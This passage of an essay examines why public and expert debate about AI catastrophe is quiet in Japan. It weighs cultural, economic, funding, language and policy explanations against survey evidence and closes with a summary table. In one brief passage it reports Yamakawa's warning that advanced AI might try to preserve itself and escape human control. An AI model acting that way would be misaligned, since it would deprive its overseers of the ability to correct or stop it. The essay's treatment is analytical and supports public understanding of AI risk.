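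Not every statement about culture is essentialist. Karpus and colleagues found that people in Japan felt guiltier on average than Americans about exploiting an AI, and they could report this without claiming that everyone in Japan felt that way or that their ancestors had. The reasoning becomes circular when someone infers a national character from an average and then uses that character to explain the average.

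### Can an invented image still be true?

The critics' evidence concerns where the image came from and whose interests it served. It cannot show that the image is false, because a claim can serve its promoters and still be true. Researchers have to ask people in Japan whether they are fond of robots, as Bartneck, MacDorman and others did. Those comparisons weakened the claim more than any history of its promoters could.

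An image can also become true because people promote it. Much of Scotland's system of clan tartans dates from the 19th century, but Scots who wear their family's tartan at a wedding may feel strongly about it. Similarly, people who grew up with television reports about helpful robots and school trips to robot exhibitions may have become fond of robots, even if the story about Shinto is mostly modern. Researchers could test this version of the friendly-robot explanation against the one about ancient animism by comparing generations. If publicity made people fond of robots, those who grew up with the campaigns should like robots more than their grandparents do.

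*Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis, is the best recent defence of taking the stories seriously. Gray accepts much of what Robertson, Šabanović and Kovacic say but objects that they mainly deconstruct roboticists' stories. People also act on these stories. Since 2020, a volunteer project called Robot Friendly has given shops and cafés a blue sticker that tells customers they may bring their robot inside. A Waseda researcher who develops care robots told Gray that people in Japan have long befriended robots, beginning with comics and animation.

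One of Gray's interviewees, a retired man who is an ambassador for Robot Friendly, lives with a small, cuddly companion robot called Sakura. He says he couldn't live without her, and he credits characters such as Doraemon with getting people in Japan used to the idea of a robot in the family. That much fits the friendly-robot explanation, but capable humanoid robots frighten him, and he told Gray that "we might be conquered by them in the future." He trusts Sakura because she depends on him. One man proves little about a country, but his case shows that someone can love a robot, give Doraemon some of the credit and still fear that machines will take over.

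Gray acknowledges most of the thesis's limits. The interviewees build robots, sell them or live with them, and the thesis leaves out elderly people who receive robot care, workers who might lose their jobs, and critics. Gray contrasts a Japanese hope for symbiosis with a Western fear of replacement, but much of the Western evidence comes from Gray's own job at 1X, which makes humanoid robots. The contrast again treats the West as a single culture, though Gray also discusses how American and European debates differ.

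Japanese and foreign commentators have since moved from discussing robots to discussing chatbots, as Allen's article in the online magazine Unseen Japan shows. The journalist Akira Ikegami says that Japan is the only country with a cute nickname for ChatGPT, a claim that is hard to check and a minor example of nihonjinron, or writing about Japanese uniqueness. Allen's counterexample is a student who was embarrassed when her father used ChatGPT to turn a family photograph into a cartoon for his Facebook profile, and who told him to stop feeding her pictures to AI. Her complaint would be hard to explain by Shinto, though it is no more representative than the nickname.

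### The image today

The Japanese government and its partners are still promoting the image. At the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro led the design of a pavilion that traced androids back to *haniwa*, clay figures placed around burial mounds in roughly the fourth to sixth centuries. This lineage has a gap of about a thousand years between the last *haniwa* and the first clockwork dolls. In a 2017 interview, Ishiguro had resisted talk of "Japanese culture" because of the essentialist assumptions behind it.

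Kovacic, in *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, a review of Robertson's book, names Dubai and South Korea among the places that also use new technology to improve their image abroad. South Korea promotes robots, yet its people were the most likely of the nine nationalities in Deltapoll's survey to call extinction from AI a global priority. If official enthusiasm for robots has reduced such fears in Japan, it has not had the same effect in South Korea.

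Promotion could still affect what people discuss. Šabanović argues that when institutions present a new technology as the natural continuation of a tradition, they hide concerns about it and make public debate seem unnecessary. The government's Moonshot programme, launched in 2020, aims to produce robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, "evolve in intelligence" and act alongside people. Many Western researchers would see such a machine as the beginning of the danger, but the programme describes it as a partner. Gray writes that the Osaka pavilion also asked visitors to imagine how they would live with robots and assumed that they should. Promotion of this kind could keep debate quiet even in a country whose people had never felt any special love for robots.

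## Other explanations for the quiet debate about AI catastrophe

People who work on AI safety in Japan have their own explanations for why so few others there discuss catastrophe, and most of these have nothing to do with robots. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who contrasted America's Terminator with Japan's Astro Boy, is one of them. In Kadoi's *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Yamakawa listed eight reasons why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future:

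1. Polytheism and anime with friendly AI lead people to see AI as a partner and underestimate the danger.
2. People practise *sontaku*, which means guessing what superiors want and acting on it without being told. This discourages them from pointing out risks.
3. They prefer to discuss specific situations, such as how to set a regulation, rather than abstract dangers.
4. Officials favour "agile governance", or flexible responses to new technology, which often delays action on long-term risks.
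5. Few people understand how fast AI is progressing or how feasible human-level AI is.
6. The danger is so enormous that it is hard to see as real.
7. Most of the discussion is in English.
8. Japan has little presence in AI technology or risk strategy, so people abroad expect little of it.

Only the first is the friendly-robot explanation. The list comes from experience rather than data, and Yamakawa did not rank the reasons.

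Yamakawa's work suggests that the first reason is not enough to stop people worrying. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) warns that advanced AI might try to preserve itself as a means to its other goals and could escape human control. He also proposes that it may converge on benevolent values, but only under certain conditions. Kadoi, who started the forum discussion to promote alignment in Japan, similarly says that an animist and polytheist background prompted the question of how humans and advanced AI could live together.

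### Deference and concrete cases

Sontaku became a household word in 2017, when critics accused officials of selling public land cheaply because they guessed that the sale would please Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. If sontaku keeps people quiet about AI, they should be franker in anonymous polls than at work. That would fit the contrast between Japan's quiet institutions and the large share of the public who agreed with Deltapoll's statement about extinction.

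If this explanation is right, officials should also talk more about AI catastrophe once their superiors raise it. It may soon be possible to test this. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi named loss of control as one of the security challenges of advanced AI, according to the Jiji Press story *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

But sontaku is also a convenient explanation. In 2012 the chairman of a parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident used his introduction to the English edition of its report to blame Japan's "reflexive obedience". Critics objected that blaming the culture excused the people who had made the decisions. Employees in many countries hesitate to contradict their bosses, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers in Japan hesitate more than those elsewhere.

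A New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years developed the third reason in Kadoi's discussion, that people in Japan prefer concrete, contextual arguments to abstract ones. An abstract argument starts from a small chance of a very specific disaster and concludes that people must act urgently to prevent it. The lawyer thought an argument would do better in Japan if it started from a very high chance of social disruption and concluded that people urgently need to gather information. The lawyer admitted that "perhaps most of the world" also prefers concrete arguments, in which case the preference can't explain why Japan is different.

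This explanation predicts that an actual incident would attract more attention than a decade of arguments, and one recently did. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, an essay by a research engineer in Tokyo, reports that a major Japanese newspaper gave front-page coverage the next day to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But such a story would probably make front pages in most countries.

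Cultural explanations also contradict one another. *Reconciling tradition and innovation*, Nakayama's article for the World Economic Forum, attributes Japan's slow adoption of AI to an ingrained aversion to failure and risk. But people that cautious ought to worry more about catastrophe. Another participant in Kadoi's discussion suggested as much, arguing that well-grounded warnings should succeed in Japan because the country is famously risk-averse. Since Japanese culture can be used to explain either calm or caution, neither explanation means much unless someone measures the cultural trait separately from the attitude to AI.

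### A shortage of workers

About 30% of people in Japan are 65 or older, and many employers can't find enough staff. Mickey Mikitani, who runs the internet company Rakuten, argues in the Taipei Times that this makes AI welcome. He also says Japan's long experience of working with machines makes it easy to imagine AI helping people rather than replacing them. Rakuten develops its own AI models and would benefit from this optimism.

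An earlier version of this argument appears in *The Meaning of Robots* (Okumura, 2014), which offered an "easy explanation" for why Japanese engineers built robots for social services while Americans built military ones. The United States had a huge arms industry and a steady supply of young immigrants, while Japan had an ageing population, little immigration and strict limits on arms exports. Okumura, a former trade official, thought these differences made cultural explanations unnecessary. Some politicians' preference for robots over immigrant workers also fits this explanation.

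If a shortage of workers makes people calm about AI, other ageing countries should be calm too. Most of the eight countries compared earlier fit this pattern. Germany, South Korea, Poland and China are all ageing, and their people are fairly calm about AI products. India and the United States are younger and much more nervous. Israel is the exception, with a young population and the lowest nervousness of the eight. Thailand, outside that comparison, doesn't fit either, because its population is ageing quickly but its people are nervous. Ageing still predicts which countries are calm at least as well as stories or religion do.

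The labor shortage explanation fits the evidence within Japan less well. Companies short of workers should be quick to adopt AI, but Mikitani says only half of Japanese firms use generative AI (the kind that produces text and images), compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. A shortage in one occupation, such as nursing, also doesn't protect jobs in another, such as translation, and in surveys cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japanese workers report high levels of anxiety about losing their jobs to AI.

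Lifetime employment may have made industrial robots less threatening to Japanese workers. Large Japanese companies traditionally kept their regular employees until retirement, so a welder whose task went to a robot could expect another job in the same firm. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Adachi and colleagues which found that robots increased employment in Japan, because the industries that used them became more productive and expanded. Many American studies have found that robots replaced workers. Aoki and colleagues suggest that these different experiences may influence what people now expect from AI.

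If this explanation is right, people with secure jobs should worry less, and there is some evidence that they do. The economist Masayuki Morikawa found that workers in Japan on non-standard contracts were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, as were younger workers, who have longer careers ahead of them. The same is probably true in other countries. Lifetime employment also offers no protection from a superintelligence, so it can explain why people are calm about automation better than why they rarely discuss extinction.

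### Who is paid to worry

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who have worked at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, and warned that superintelligence would lead to human extinction by the end of the decade. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, reported this three days later. Japan has no company that builds frontier models, so resignations like Coxon's reach it as foreign news.

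The lack of frontier developers also gives people in Japan a less obvious reason to discuss the subject. One participant in Kadoi's discussion asked why it mattered to promote alignment in Japan, since progress seemed to come from the United States. But a country doesn't need a leading AI company to have a prominent debate. Canada doesn't have one, yet Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent people warning about AI, works in Montreal.

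Funding may matter as much as location. Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, reports in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that volunteers run most of the country's AI safety groups. They held about 80 events in a year, so some interest clearly exists. But people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and received only tiny sums for hiring venues. Some researchers who come from abroad work independently for six months, run out of money and leave the field.

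The government's Japan AI Safety Institute has much more money. Its funding rose from about $2.4 million in the 2024 supplementary budget to about $56 million a year later. It had 31 staff in April 2026, and the prime minister wants about 200. But Koskinen says the institute gives no grants, has published no evaluations of frontier models, and has many staff on loan from companies and ministries. Koskinen is seeking $2.1 million from donors and so has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

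The engineer who described the newspaper's front page disagrees with Koskinen about the main problem. The engineer, who works on a contract for the institute, thinks more money would achieve little until the government decides what to specialise in. Singapore has concentrated on testing AI systems, and South Korea's safety institute evaluates the models in a national competition every six months.

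Whichever of them is right, a shortage of paid specialists would produce a quiet debate even if the public were terrified. This explanation fits the gap between Japanese institutions and public opinion better than any theory based on attitudes toward robots, but it cannot explain why AI products make so few people nervous.

### Warnings in English

Kadoi's discussion is an example of the language barrier. Kadoi replied to the comments nearly a year and a half after asking the question, apologised for the delay and said that translation software had been necessary. Koskinen says many decision-makers in Japan would like to learn about AI risk but don't have enough material in Japanese.

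Two members of Koskinen's own group are less convinced. In *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, one argues that a lack of machine translation can't be the problem, because every web browser already offers it, though careful human translation might help. The other agrees and thinks the real problem is that nobody has explained why British and American views on AI are relevant in Japan, which translating more essays would not fix.

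If language were the main obstacle, the debate should grow as translation improves and Japanese publications take up the subject. Both are happening. *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか* ("Will AI destroy humanity?"), on MIT Technology Review's Japanese site, answers readers' questions about extinction and regulation. In October 2026, an editorial in *Shimbun Akahata* called an international agreement on AI risks urgent. But the debate also grew in English-speaking countries in 2026, so any growth in Japan is not necessarily due to better translation.

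Language probably matters more for researchers, who have to read long technical arguments, than for the public, who can learn the basic fear from a paragraph in a newspaper. People in Japan were the most likely in Pew's survey to have heard a lot about AI, so news about it evidently reaches them whatever language it was first written in.

### Explaining pessimism instead of calm

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's March 2026 article instead suggests three reasons why people in Japan are so pessimistic about AI, especially compared with people elsewhere in Asia.

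One explanation is pessimism about the economy. People in Japan are more pessimistic about their economic future than people in other Asian countries, and people who expect hard times tend to focus on what they might lose. A second explanation is low trust in government, business, charities and the media, which are also the institutions promoting AI. Distrust of the state also made many people slow to accept the government's My Number identity card. A third explanation is that few people use AI. About 19% of employees in Japan used it at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries the OECD studied. In one official survey, about 40% of non-users said they didn't need AI, and a similar share didn't know how to use it.

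These reasons explain Japan's modest hopes for AI, but economic gloom and distrust should also make people nervous about it, and in Japan they apparently don't. The foundation didn't set out to explain why they don't.

Low use might explain both attitudes, since someone who never uses a chatbot has little reason to be excited or nervous about AI. The foundation emphasises the lack of enthusiasm and grants that pessimism may also be a reason not to use AI. If low use keeps people calm, nervousness should rise as more people use AI. Nervousness has risen since 2023, though other things have changed too.

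### The fear of falling behind

The government treats slow progress as the greater danger. Its AI Basic Plan of December 2025, which the foundation quotes, states that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind." Officials had already spoken of Japan's "digital defeat" by other rich countries, and the ruling party wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. The AI law parliament passed in May 2025 has no penalties. In July 2026 slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists misinformation and intellectual property among the government's AI safety concerns.

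By contrast, Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University argues in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper for the American think tank CSIS, that public calm came first and is the main reason Japan relies on voluntary guidelines. Ichikawa writes that the Japanese public doesn't share Western anxiety about human-level AI, partly because of religion and popular culture. On this account, friendly robots affect AI policy through public opinion.

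In a Kyodo News poll from April 2023, nearly 70% of people in Japan wanted AI development to be regulated, so a government following its voters might have written a stricter law. Ichikawa also gives reasons for the guidelines that don't depend on public opinion. Precautionary laws are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and most Japanese businesses follow official guidance even when it is voluntary.

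Ichikawa's history suggests that officials pay more attention to other governments. Japan announced its AI safety institute a month after Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023. Ichikawa thinks that in 2024 the ruling party proposed reporting duties for developers of advanced AI mainly to avoid criticism from abroad for having inadequate laws. Takaichi's speech fits this pattern, since she raised the loss of control at an international meeting and called for cooperation. But she did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026). Governments decline to sign documents for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that she puts competitiveness first.

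Fear of falling behind cannot be the whole explanation. American leaders are at least as worried about losing to China, yet the United States has one of the loudest debates about AI catastrophe. This may be because companies, universities and private donors pay people to take part in the American debate, so it doesn't depend on the government. In Japan, where such money is scarce, official priorities probably have more influence on what experts work on.

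### How workers in Japan and the United States reacted to the same forecast

Aoki and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of how people in Japan and the United States react to news about AI. In May and June 2024 they surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in sales, administration, engineering, planning, specialist and creative jobs. Their analysis covers 1,726 people in Japan and 2,399 in the United States.

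Participants first estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace. The researchers then told a random half that a well-known study put the figure at 14%, and told the other half 47%. Everyone then answered the questions again. Because the split was random, later differences between the halves should come from the number they were given.

The two groups of workers started with almost the same expectations. The median participant in each country thought AI would replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five. The median forecast for ten years was 30% in Japan and 33% in the United States. These similar forecasts count against the idea that people in Japan are calm because they expect little from AI, at least among white-collar workers.

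Most participants didn't change their minds. Even for the ten-year forecast, 59% in Japan and 46% in the United States kept their original answer. Those who did revise mostly moved towards the number they had read.

In Japan, 75% of workers who had read the higher number wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who had read the lower one. In the United States the figure was 63% in both groups. The researchers used the randomly assigned numbers to isolate the effect of changed beliefs. They estimated that expecting AI to replace one more percentage point of jobs within a year made workers in Japan who didn't already use generative AI at work 4.9 percentage points more likely to want to. The American estimate was close to zero. American workers who came to expect more replacement instead expected less demand for their own jobs, especially if they had degrees.

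Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attributes the difference to a "catch-up" effect. In Japan, 31% of the participants used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans. Workers who have never tried it can respond to alarming news by learning to use it, which many of the Americans had already done.

The contrast is less certain than it sounds. Seeing the numbers changed people's beliefs only slightly, so the estimated effects of those beliefs are unreliable. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of this, was between 5.5 and 9.5, and researchers generally want at least 10. The study also did not report a direct test of the difference between the countries. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that the gap in willingness to use AI is borderline statistically significant, and that the gap in expected demand could easily be due to chance. Indeed's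 Japanese affiliate paid for the survey.

The experiment was about jobs and didn't mention extinction, but it shows how a warning can lead to action that looks like enthusiasm. Some workers in Japan might rush to try AI because they have become more worried about being replaced, and an observer could mistake this for a love of machines.

### Three facts to explain together

A good theory has to explain why AI products make few people in Japan nervous, why few people there trust the companies and officials responsible for AI, and why experts and politicians have said little about extinction. The friendly-robot explanation fits the low nervousness but suggests trust should be higher. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's reasons fit the low trust but not the low nervousness. The shortage of paid specialists explains only why experts and politicians have said little about extinction.

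AI's apparent remoteness comes closest to explaining all three facts. Most people in Japan rarely used AI, foreign companies built it, and the people worried about it mostly wrote in English. This would leave people calm without making them trusting, and would give experts little reason to speak up. But distrust of Japanese institutions predates chatbots, and workers in Japan expected AI to replace about as many jobs as Americans did. Israelis are also just as calm, though AI can hardly seem remote in a country with a large technology industry. The three facts may have different causes.

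If people in Japan have been calm because AI seemed remote, nervousness and public debate should both increase as people use it more and incidents reach the front page. If animism or childhood reading keeps them calm, both should change slowly, perhaps over a generation. The changes since 2023 favour the first explanation, though culture could still have influenced how calm people were to begin with.

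| Explanation | What it predicts | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly robots and animism | People trust AI and dismiss warnings | Poorly: trust is low, and at least 40% agreed with the extinction statement |
| Sontaku | People are franker in polls than at work | Plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it |
| Preference for concrete cases | Incidents attract more attention than arguments | Well, but this is probably true everywhere |
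| Ageing and labour shortage | Ageing countries are calm, and their firms adopt AI quickly | Partly: most are calm, but Japanese firms are slow |
| Lifetime employment | Workers with secure jobs worry less | Well for jobs, but it says little about extinction |
| Few frontier developers or paid specialists | Experts are quiet whatever the public thinks | Well, but it doesn't explain low nervousness |
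| Warnings in English | Debate grows as translation improves | Fairly well for researchers, less so for the public |
| Low use and knowledge of AI | People are neither excited nor nervous until they use AI more | Fairly well, though workers expected as much job replacement as Americans did |
| Economic gloom and low trust | People are pessimistic and nervous | Half right: they are pessimistic but not nervous |
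| Government fear of falling behind | Officials promote AI and avoid binding rules | Well for policy, but the United States has the same fear and a loud debate |
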